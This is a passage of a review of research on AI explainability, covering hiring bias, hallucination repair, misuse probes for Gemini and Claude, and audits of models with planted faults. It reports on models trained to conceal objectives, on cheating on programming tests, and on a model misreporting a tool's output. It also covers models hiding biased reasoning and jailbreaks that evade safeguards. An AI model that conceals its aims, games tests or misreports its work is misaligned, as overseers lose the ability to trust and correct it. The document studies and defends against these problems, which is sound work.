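Logging at the time of the decision helps the lender answer later complaints. If an applicant complains in September about a decision from February, the lender may no longer have access to the model that wrote the summary, and an explanation from the September model would describe a different system.

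The delta is less reliable as a warning. It could have been zero in the lender's case, because the new model linked to the same payslips as the old one even though it was drawing on the cover notes. It can also be large when only the attribution settings have changed, as in Nguyen's test. Morgan gives no formula or threshold for the delta, so an organisation would have to work out for itself which changes matter.

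Morgan's routine suggestions would help the lender more. Morgan suggests that changes to models, prompts and document searches should have to pass tests and get approval before release. Each control would have a named owner, a schedule for checking it and a list of the evidence required. Someone would then mark each control as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A lender that wrote "we test every update" in its policy would have to produce the test results.

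Morgan calls the design conceptual and says that it needs validation in real organisations.

### When to tell users about an update

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how people who work with a system learn when to rely on it, and how an update can make that knowledge wrong without anyone telling them. But if a developer announced every small change, users would stop reading the announcements.

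Their proposal has two parts. The organisation first defines broad levels of acceptable functioning, and an update that moves the system to another level leads to escalation, such as a rollback or a new assessment. For updates that stay within a level, they propose a rule:

disclose the update if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

Here *m*(*t*₀) is the list of measurements at launch, *m*(*t*ᵢ) is the same list after update *i*, and ε is the threshold. The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a smaller update changes the lender's three results from 0.97, 0.73 and 0.71 to 0.96, 0.66 and 0.67. Each result still passes its own test, but the differences add up to 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.10 the lender would tell its officers. Because the rule compares each version with the launch version, it also detects a series of small declines.

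Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with a hypothetical system that advises on stroke patients. After an update, the system is slightly more accurate overall but recommends a transfer to another hospital more often for some elderly patients. They suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Managers would get a summary and auditors a full record, and the hospital would log that staff had acknowledged the notice.

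The example also shows a weakness in the rule. If the hospital measured only overall accuracy and calibration, Δ might stay small and the rule would never trigger a notice. The rule works here only if the hospital also measures recommendations by age group. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each case and accept that these need more work.

A notice also describes what changed without explaining why. That may be enough for a doctor who only has to be more careful with certain patients. But the doctor might not read the notice, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. The paper on notices is conceptual and lists testing how different notices affect users as future work.

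### What is required and what is advised

Most of the official texts on this subject are voluntary, and those that are binding cover only certain systems.

| Text | Status | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, MANAGE 4.1 | Voluntary | Plans for monitoring a system after deployment, including user feedback, appeals, incident response and change management |
| NIST, MANAGE 4.2 | Voluntary | Measurable activities for continual improvement, built into system updates |
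| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract demands it | Continual improvement of the organisation's system for managing AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life |
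| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding on deployers of most listed high-risk systems | A clear explanation, for people seriously affected by a decision, of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

NIST's two entries and the ISO standard would cover the lender's whole cycle, but they concern monitoring and management in general, so an organisation could follow all three without testing whether any explanation is true.

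The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Pathak writes that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026, which was the original date. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13, so a lender should check the amended text for each article before relying on a date.

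Pathak also describes Article 13 as a duty to explain individual decisions on demand, which is closer to Article 86. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, the kind of system in his case study.

It isn't clear whether the Act would cover the lender's summaries. It lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they don't profile people. A summary that comments on the stability of someone's income could well count as profiling.

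Updating a covered system can have legal consequences. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change counts as a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. The provider then needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't require one, which gives developers a reason to plan their updates.

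American lenders must also give refused applicants the specific main reasons, whether or not a model was involved. A link to a payslip doesn't meet this requirement, because it supports a statement in the summary rather than explaining the officer's decision. The model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued in 2011 called for independent validation and continued monitoring, and it shaped how many banks work. In Canada, the banking supervisor's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, extends similar expectations to AI models. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank has to confirm which version applies to generative systems. Ramachandram and colleagues point out that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or specify how to measure one, so the lender has to choose and defend thresholds such as its 60 points.

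### How common such programmes are, and whether they work

The available figures on adoption are indirect and two years old. In McKinsey's 2024 global survey on AI, 40 percent of respondents considered explainability a key risk of generative AI, but only 17 percent said their organisations were working to reduce it. The question didn't distinguish between a one-off report and a programme that repeats its tests after each update, so the share of organisations with such a programme is presumably smaller.

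Studies of models' internal workings seem to be rarer still. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) believed they were the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance, and described the approach as not yet widely adopted. Morgan writes that there is little empirical work on how organisations log explanations or escalate problems in practice.

There is even less evidence that programmes improve explanations from one release to the next. In Pathak's case, the firm restricted the system after an alert. If the figures are reliable, the debt score fell from 0.20 to 0.19, then rose to 0.23 within ten weeks. OpenAI measures monitorability with each major model, which revealed a decline with GPT-6 Astra but didn't prevent it.

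Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results for autoencoders on three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each autoencoder's explanations became more informative during training. The one for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two, yet did best on four of five tests of what its explanations revealed. But the three autoencoders had different training budgets, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison between models.

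A convincing study would apply the same tests to several consecutive releases and compare organisations that run a programme with similar ones that only check accuracy. It would have to record the harmful errors that reached customers as well as the explanation scores. The lender could contribute a small part of this evidence by recording in its log which faults the deletion test found but the accuracy test missed.

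## Evidence on bias and false statements

NIST ties its suggested explanation techniques to two risks, harmful bias and confabulation. To establish that a technique reduces either risk, researchers have to show that it detects the problem, that the finding leads to a repair, and that the repair works better than something simpler, such as a new instruction. Many studies show that a technique detects the problem. Fewer compare a repair with a simple alternative, and their results conflict.

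### Unequal treatment in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the most complete test of bias. The researchers gave language models real CVs of IT workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. Versions of each CV differed only in details that signalled race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness.

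The instructions seemed to work with short prompts, as interview rates barely differed between groups. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

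The models' written reasoning did not disclose the bias. Asking for brief reasoning before the decision removed the gap at first, but the gap returned with the top-10-percent rule. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with another model, and found none. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no acknowledgement of this in the reasoning. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her government IT skills were "transferable". It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

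To repair the bias, the researchers edited the activations of four open models. They first found a direction for race and another for gender by comparing average activations for invented applicants from each group. Then they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ_d (*u*_d · *h* − *b*_d) *u*_d

Here *u*_d is the direction for race or gender, scaled to a length of 1, and *b*_d is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If men's activations averaged 3 along the gender direction and women's averaged 1, the edit would set both to 2. In early trials, setting them to 0, as ordinary erasure does, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

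With prompts where the anti-bias instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. When CVs had no names, the models favoured candidates who mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those who mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The edit also removed most of this difference, although the researchers had found the race direction using different texts.

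The edit had side effects, which varied by model:

| Model | Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. But this can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B, because even closing a 12-point racial gap by raising one group to the other's level would raise the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would have to check whom it accepts as well as whether it treats groups equally.

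### Do simpler repairs work?

Later work confirms that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models through an API with 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. The models scored each CV from 1 to 10, once under each of 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Instructing the models to ignore name and gender reduced this difference by only 0.02 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. Nobody seems to have repeated the internal edit on hiring decisions.

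Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical, so the result confirms only that the name carried the gender signal in these CVs. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages led to bias even after names were removed. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42 percent of the requests in which their filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

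Newer models sometimes need a different correction for bias than older ones, or none. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. No later model significantly favoured White applicants, and some favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

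The trend from 2023 depends on a single early model, but it shows how a correction for bias can become outdated. If the staffing firm had compensated for GPT-3.5-turbo's preference by adding points for Black applicants, the same adjustment would have increased the bias of several later models. The result for GPT-5.4-mini also does not guarantee that the firm's own product is fair, since Karvonen and Marks found that a longer prompt could bring back a bias that had not appeared with a short one.

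### When a better bias score misleads

An internal edit can improve a bias score without making the model's judgements fairer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, demonstrated this with BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes. Some BBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't say, and the correct answer is "unknown". The score for these questions is

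score = *a* × (2*s* − 1)

where *a* is the share of questions on which the model names a person, and *s* is the share of those answers that fit a stereotype. If a model names someone in 90 percent of cases and 70 percent of its choices fit the stereotype, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it names someone in only 50 percent of cases and its preference stays the same, the score falls to 0.20.

Li and colleagues subtracted a stereotype direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The bias score fell in all 11 categories, such as age and religion. On questions where the text gives the answer, a second score that ignores "unknown" answers fell in only eight categories, but it was close to zero before the edit and had little room to fall. A more serious problem is that in a further test, 20.8 percent of the answers to such questions wrongly changed to "unknown".

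Among the age questions that the model answered, stereotyped choices fell from 51.5 to 46.1 percent with a one-line instruction and rose to 55.2 percent with the edit.

The apparent contradiction with Karvonen and Marks may come from differences in the edits and the tasks. Li and colleagues used a strength of 8 at a single layer. In their formula, a strength of 1 removes the activation's component along the direction, while a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, but moved activations only as far as a midpoint. Their hiring task also required a yes or no answer, so a model couldn't lower its score by declining to answer.

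Li and colleagues found a real improvement in Llama-3.2-3B, whose preference scores fell in all six categories tested without a general drop in how often it answered. For Qwen, a direction computed from the gradients of the answer options distorted the answer rate much less. In 17 percent of the 99 combinations of settings, answering less often explained more than half of the change in the score. A fall in the score can therefore be informative, but it should be reported with the answer rate.

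Activations can also give a misleading picture of bias. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes recommendation systems in which steering reduced the internal gender signal, but the differences between recommendations did not shrink correspondingly. Removing the signal seemed to destabilise the recommendations instead.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found the opposite mismatch when they gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or White applicants. The models treated both groups alike, but their activations still differed between the groups. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations could flip nearly all decisions. In Gemma-3, this worked strongly in one direction and hardly at all in the other, while Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. Their paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, is a preliminary draft and doesn't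 represent the views of their employer, the Bank of England.

The researchers multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40, so the experiment shows what a much stronger signal could do, not what the ordinary one does. But the draft reports that another model could find prompts that produced bias against Black applicants even though the prompts didn't ask for it. A lender that has tested only one prompt therefore has some reason to test others. Sparse autoencoders didn't help find the cause, because the researchers couldn't trace the difference to particular features.

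### Two opposite results on correcting errors

Two studies of steering reached opposite results on false statements. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to distinguish activations that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction just before the model began to answer, trying six strengths on each model, including pushes in the reverse direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

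Ravulapalli and colleagues, whose probes could sometimes find the right pairing of noun and task when a model answered wrongly, also tried to correct those answers. Steering raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Both studies include Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the contrast. The tasks and the methods can:

| | Roy and colleagues | Ravulapalli and colleagues |
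|---|---|---|
| Question | Trivia, with a free answer | Which task did the prompt pair with this noun? |
| Source of the right answer | Training data, if the model learned it | The prompt |
| What the probe reads | Whether the answer is likely to be wrong | Which task is the right one |
| Direction of the push | The same for every question | From the model's answer towards the probe's |
| When the push applies | Every wrong answer | Only when the probe and the model disagree |
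| Result | No corrections | Accuracy up by 0.7 to 43 points |

If a model names the wrong river in answer to a trivia question, steering it away from "wrong" in general doesn't specify the right river, and can't supply the name if the model never learned it. In the pairing task, the right answer is always in the prompt, and the probe identifies a particular task to steer towards.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also checked that their intervention could work. Pushing towards the correct task, instead of the one the probe found, repaired 18 to 100 percent of errors, depending on the model. A push of the same size in a random direction repaired 2 to 18 percent. Roy and colleagues describe no comparable check. Their result may mean that the probe's direction doesn't control errors, or that one push at one position was the wrong kind of intervention. They accept that their experiments can't distinguish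 these explanations.

Steering raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 32.3 to 75.2 percent, but the two models that were already right almost 90 percent of the time gained only 0.7 and 2.0 points. It also made 36 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct answers wrong, although the model's overall accuracy rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. In a second implementation with a fixed setting for where to intervene, steering corrected at most 18.9 percent of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family.

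For this task, an ordinary program would be a simpler fix, because it could search the prompt for the noun and read off its partner. Steering would be more useful where no such program exists, for example if the staffing firm's model confused the employers of two applicants whose histories appeared in long letters. Ravulapalli and colleagues haven't tested steering on text like that.

The two studies agree more closely on detection. Roy and colleagues compared their probes with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Confidence detected errors better than the probes in all but the two smallest models. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe. The size of the largest advantage is unclear, because the abstract gives it as 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and the results table as 0.101.

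In Ravulapalli and colleagues' tests, disagreement between the probe and the model's answer had an AUC 0.079 higher, on average, than the model's confidence. But its advantage over another simple measure, how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible answers, could be due to chance. A firm that can get probabilities from its supplier should therefore try confidence and spread before it pays for access to activations.

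A probe can, however, give a warning before the model writes anything, so software could look up a source first. Roy and colleagues found that the probe's signal was significantly stronger before the first word than a few words later in only two of the seven models. After a standard correction for running several tests, the difference was significant in only one.

### Goodfire's 58 percent

Goodfire, the company behind the recent work on readable neurons, used probes to train a model rather than to steer it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report that their method made Google's open model Gemma-3-12B 58 percent less likely to hallucinate, though this is the company's own figure. The questions put to the model call for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. They come from 2025 work by Obeso and colleagues, who had also used activations to monitor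 models.

The method works in four steps:

1. One probe marks each name, date or other checkable claim in an answer, and a second estimates whether the model invented it.
2. If the second probe raises an alarm, the software asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores.
4. In use, the model writes 32 possible responses to each alarm, and the software inserts the best one into the answer before the model continues.

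The headline figure therefore applies to the trained model with a monitor attached. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model alone made about 10 fewer. Inserting corrections into the text prevented another 35, apparently because the text the model generated after them was more careful. Another 13 were withdrawn or corrected, which left 42.

Much of the benefit didn't require training. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31 percent. The monitor caught 56 percent of the trained model's false claims. The trained model corrected 22 percent of the claims the monitor caught, withdrew 36 percent and handled the rest badly. Withdrawing a false date stops the reader from relying on it but doesn't supply the right one.

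The trained model did not improve just by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it made about 63 checkable claims per answer, as many as the original model. With corrections, the number fell to 59, too small a drop to explain most of the improvement. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent.

Prasad and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning to evade the reward probes by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes chose good corrections about equally well when later applied to the trained model's activations, which suggests that the precaution worked in this case, though more training could still change that.

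The evidence for using probes over simpler methods is incomplete. Using a probe to choose among 256 candidate corrections resolved almost 15 percentage points more errors than having Gemma grade its own corrections. The probes cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps, while Goodfire estimates that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. This is a large saving, but it doesn't show that the probes train a model as well as Gemini would. The main comparisons also don't include a model that looks up facts before it answers.

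Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the results. If it wrongly accepts some kinds of false claim, the probes could learn the same mistake, and the final score wouldn't show it. Goodfire checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern, but an independent test with different graders would be much stronger evidence.

### Laboratory tests and deployed products

Researchers have run name-swapping tests on commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They used their own prompts, but an employer's product may add filters, documents and a recruiter who makes the final decision. The tests of repairs to activations were further from ordinary use. All the studies described here used open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and none measured whether a repair changed who got an interview or how many false statements reached customers.

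Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software was biased. Tests of general-purpose models can't show whether it was, because that depends on the product and how employers used it.

Goodfire's results leave a similar gap, because Gemini graded the answers and no readers used them. Readers who see some claims marked as corrected might trust the unmarked ones more, including the 44 percent of false claims that the monitor missed. People readily accepted wrong answers in the experiments on reliance, so a product test would have to measure what readers believe as well as what the model writes.

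## Evidence on misuse and hidden misbehaviour

Repairs for bias and false statements have mostly been limited to laboratory research, but Google has put probes that detect misuse into products that run Gemini, and Anthropic has run such probes on live traffic. Misuse here means seeking a model's help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Hidden misbehaviour is a fault in the model that ordinary use doesn't reveal, such as a secret loyalty or behaving well only when the model seems to be under test.

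### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. A probe uses activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes at one middle layer, so it adds very little computation. It classifies only the user's prompt, not the model's answer. The task is difficult because a student asking how a famous break-in worked uses much the same words as an attacker.

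The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ is the activation for token *j* and *w* is the list of coefficients. In an invented example, each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2 and the probe catches the request. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, most of it ordinary program code, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses the request.

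In tests, the averaging probe missed 99.1 percent of the attacks in long prompts. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token still missed 87.9 percent. This weakness matters because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation after a small network has processed it, and each *v*ₕ is a pattern the probe has learned to detect. The probe finds the token that best matches each pattern and adds up those top scores, so harmless text can't dilute them. But a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. One version of this probe missed only 0.4 percent of long attacks but flagged 7.8 percent of long harmless prompts. Another version, with twice as many patterns, flagged 82.1 percent of the long harmless prompts.

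The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It averages over short windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest window:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ)

Both sums cover the ten tokens that end at position *t*. Here *s*ⱼ is a token's score and *a*ⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage still stands out in a long prompt.

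The researchers trained this probe without long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They chose its threshold using only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The test covered nine kinds of prompt, four of which were absent from training, and the training, threshold-setting and test sets had no prompts in common. For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt.

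| Test prompts | Kind used in training? | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long prompts with code | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
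| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

To rank the detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined these rates into one weighted error. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on security questions 2. The published totals are 2.64 percent for the window probe, 2.04 for Flash and 2.21 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, these totals match the individual rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the window probe's error would be about 4.2 percent, Flash's 3.1 and Pro's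 4.1. They also write that a variant of the probe beats all the language models, but Flash and Pro are slightly ahead in their results table. The probes seem to come close to the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The cheapest good detector combines a probe with a language model. Software lets a prompt through if the probe's score is low, treats it as an attack if the score is high, and sends it to the language model only if the score is in between. A pairing that used Flash on 8 percent of prompts had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a pairing that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, and the best settings were chosen using the test results, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, though the saving in cost is much clearer.

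An automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between a standard probe and the best performance available. This could make probes easier to maintain, since they may need refitting after every model update, but people still had to correct the search when it exploited flaws in its own scoring.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. The probes probably help by making careless or opportunistic misuse harder, and they use little enough computation for Google to check every prompt.

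### Anthropic's probes for weapons questions

Anthropic's system watches the answer as well as the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers while the model writes. If the score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the software combines their scores:

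*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Training such a probe raises a problem that a prompt-only probe avoids, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to classify the exchange as harmful or harmless after each token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns to weapons. Standard training would push the probe towards predicting a 50 percent chance of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

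Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. Then they weight each position's contribution to the training loss:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(*z̄*ₖ)

Here *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score at position *t*. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, the first would get less than 1 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. Without the averaging and the weighting, the probe let more attacks through.

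In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms were thus flagged for refusal. That rate would make the probe unusable on its own, but it does no harm when a better stage checks the alarms. The system used about 3.5 percent of the computing power of Anthropic's previous safeguard.

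Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent refusal rate with 0.38 percent in an earlier publication. Their own comparison table shows a smaller improvement, with the previous generation at 0.073 percent. The table also gives 0.036 percent for a two-stage system without probes.

The evidence on security is similarly limited. Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. The two-stage system without probes had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is hardly evidence that the probes made the system more secure. The probes do seem to have made it much cheaper without noticeably weakening it.

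On recorded attacks, combining the probe with the main classifier let fewer attacks through than combining the main classifier with a second language model classifier. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the main classifier's than the second classifier's did. The activations apparently contain useful signals that are harder to get from the text.

### How a probe can lower risk without explaining much

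A misuse probe needs only a score that correlates reliably with harm. It can be useful whether it responds to a malicious purpose, technical vocabulary or a mixture that no one could name, as long as it separates attacks from ordinary requests well enough. The software is also set in advance to either refuse a request or pass it on, so nobody has to understand the cause before acting. The engineer at the staffing firm, by contrast, would need to understand the cause before changing a prompt.

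A probe's score doesn't explain why it flagged a request, which is a problem when the probe is wrong. A security teacher whose question is refused can't learn from the score which words triggered the refusal. Engineers who see more false alarms after an update can move the threshold, but they can't tell from the score whether the model, the users or the attackers have changed. The misuse probes are therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals can lower risk, but only weak evidence that explanations do.

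Training a probe also depends on knowing what to look for. Google and Anthropic could collect thousands of harmful requests, but a developer who worries that a model has picked up an unknown aim has no examples to train a probe on and has to investigate the model instead.

### Audits of models with planted faults

In the best-known auditing game, by Marks and colleagues (2025), human teams examined a model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Some teams made good use of interpretability tools, but four teams are too few to measure how much the tools contributed. Participants also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

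Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate models with planted behaviours. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, secretly trying to make users emotionally attached or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule.

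With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best addition was a second model that wrote many varied prompts for the target. It raised success to 58.0 percent without access to activations, and no internal tool did as well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

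The average hides large differences between target models. On models trained on documents and only lightly trained not to confess, internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training. A developer who tested a new tool only on the easier models would therefore overestimate how well it works.

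Internal tools helped the agent investigate one model that criticised proposed AI regulations, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but the best prompt-based methods reached 15.

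A tool can also find the evidence without helping the agent reach the answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the cheating. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. The second premise of the case for explainability failed here because the agent had accurate information but didn't know what to do with it, though a stronger investigator might have.

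Anthropic reports a better result for natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and asking for tips, and the auditor had to identify the one hidden motive behind them all. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoder's descriptions and in fewer than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the training data that had planted the motive. Earlier tools had helped auditors find the motive mainly by leading them to that data.

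The two studies can be reconciled because they test different things. AuditBench is mostly a test of finding out what a model does, which enough varied prompts will often reveal. In Anthropic's game, the model's habits are visible from the start, and the task is to find the motive behind them. Internal tools may therefore be most useful when more than one explanation fits the same outputs, although two experiments with different models and tools are not enough to establish this.

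With a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, an auditor would also struggle to tell which answers were right. If each attempt independently had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would be right 94 percent of the time. But the auditor would have up to 20 different accounts of the model's motive, and in a real audit, unlike in the game, nobody knows the correct answer to check them against.

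Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

### What Anthropic's release audits found

Anthropic looks for unplanned faults of this kind before it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles alongside ordinary tests. The oracles produced free-form descriptions instead of answers to set questions. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model, so they checked that it still reconstructed activations accurately on others.

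In one test, a software tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was lying about the tool's output. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result influenced its report more than the tool's output did.

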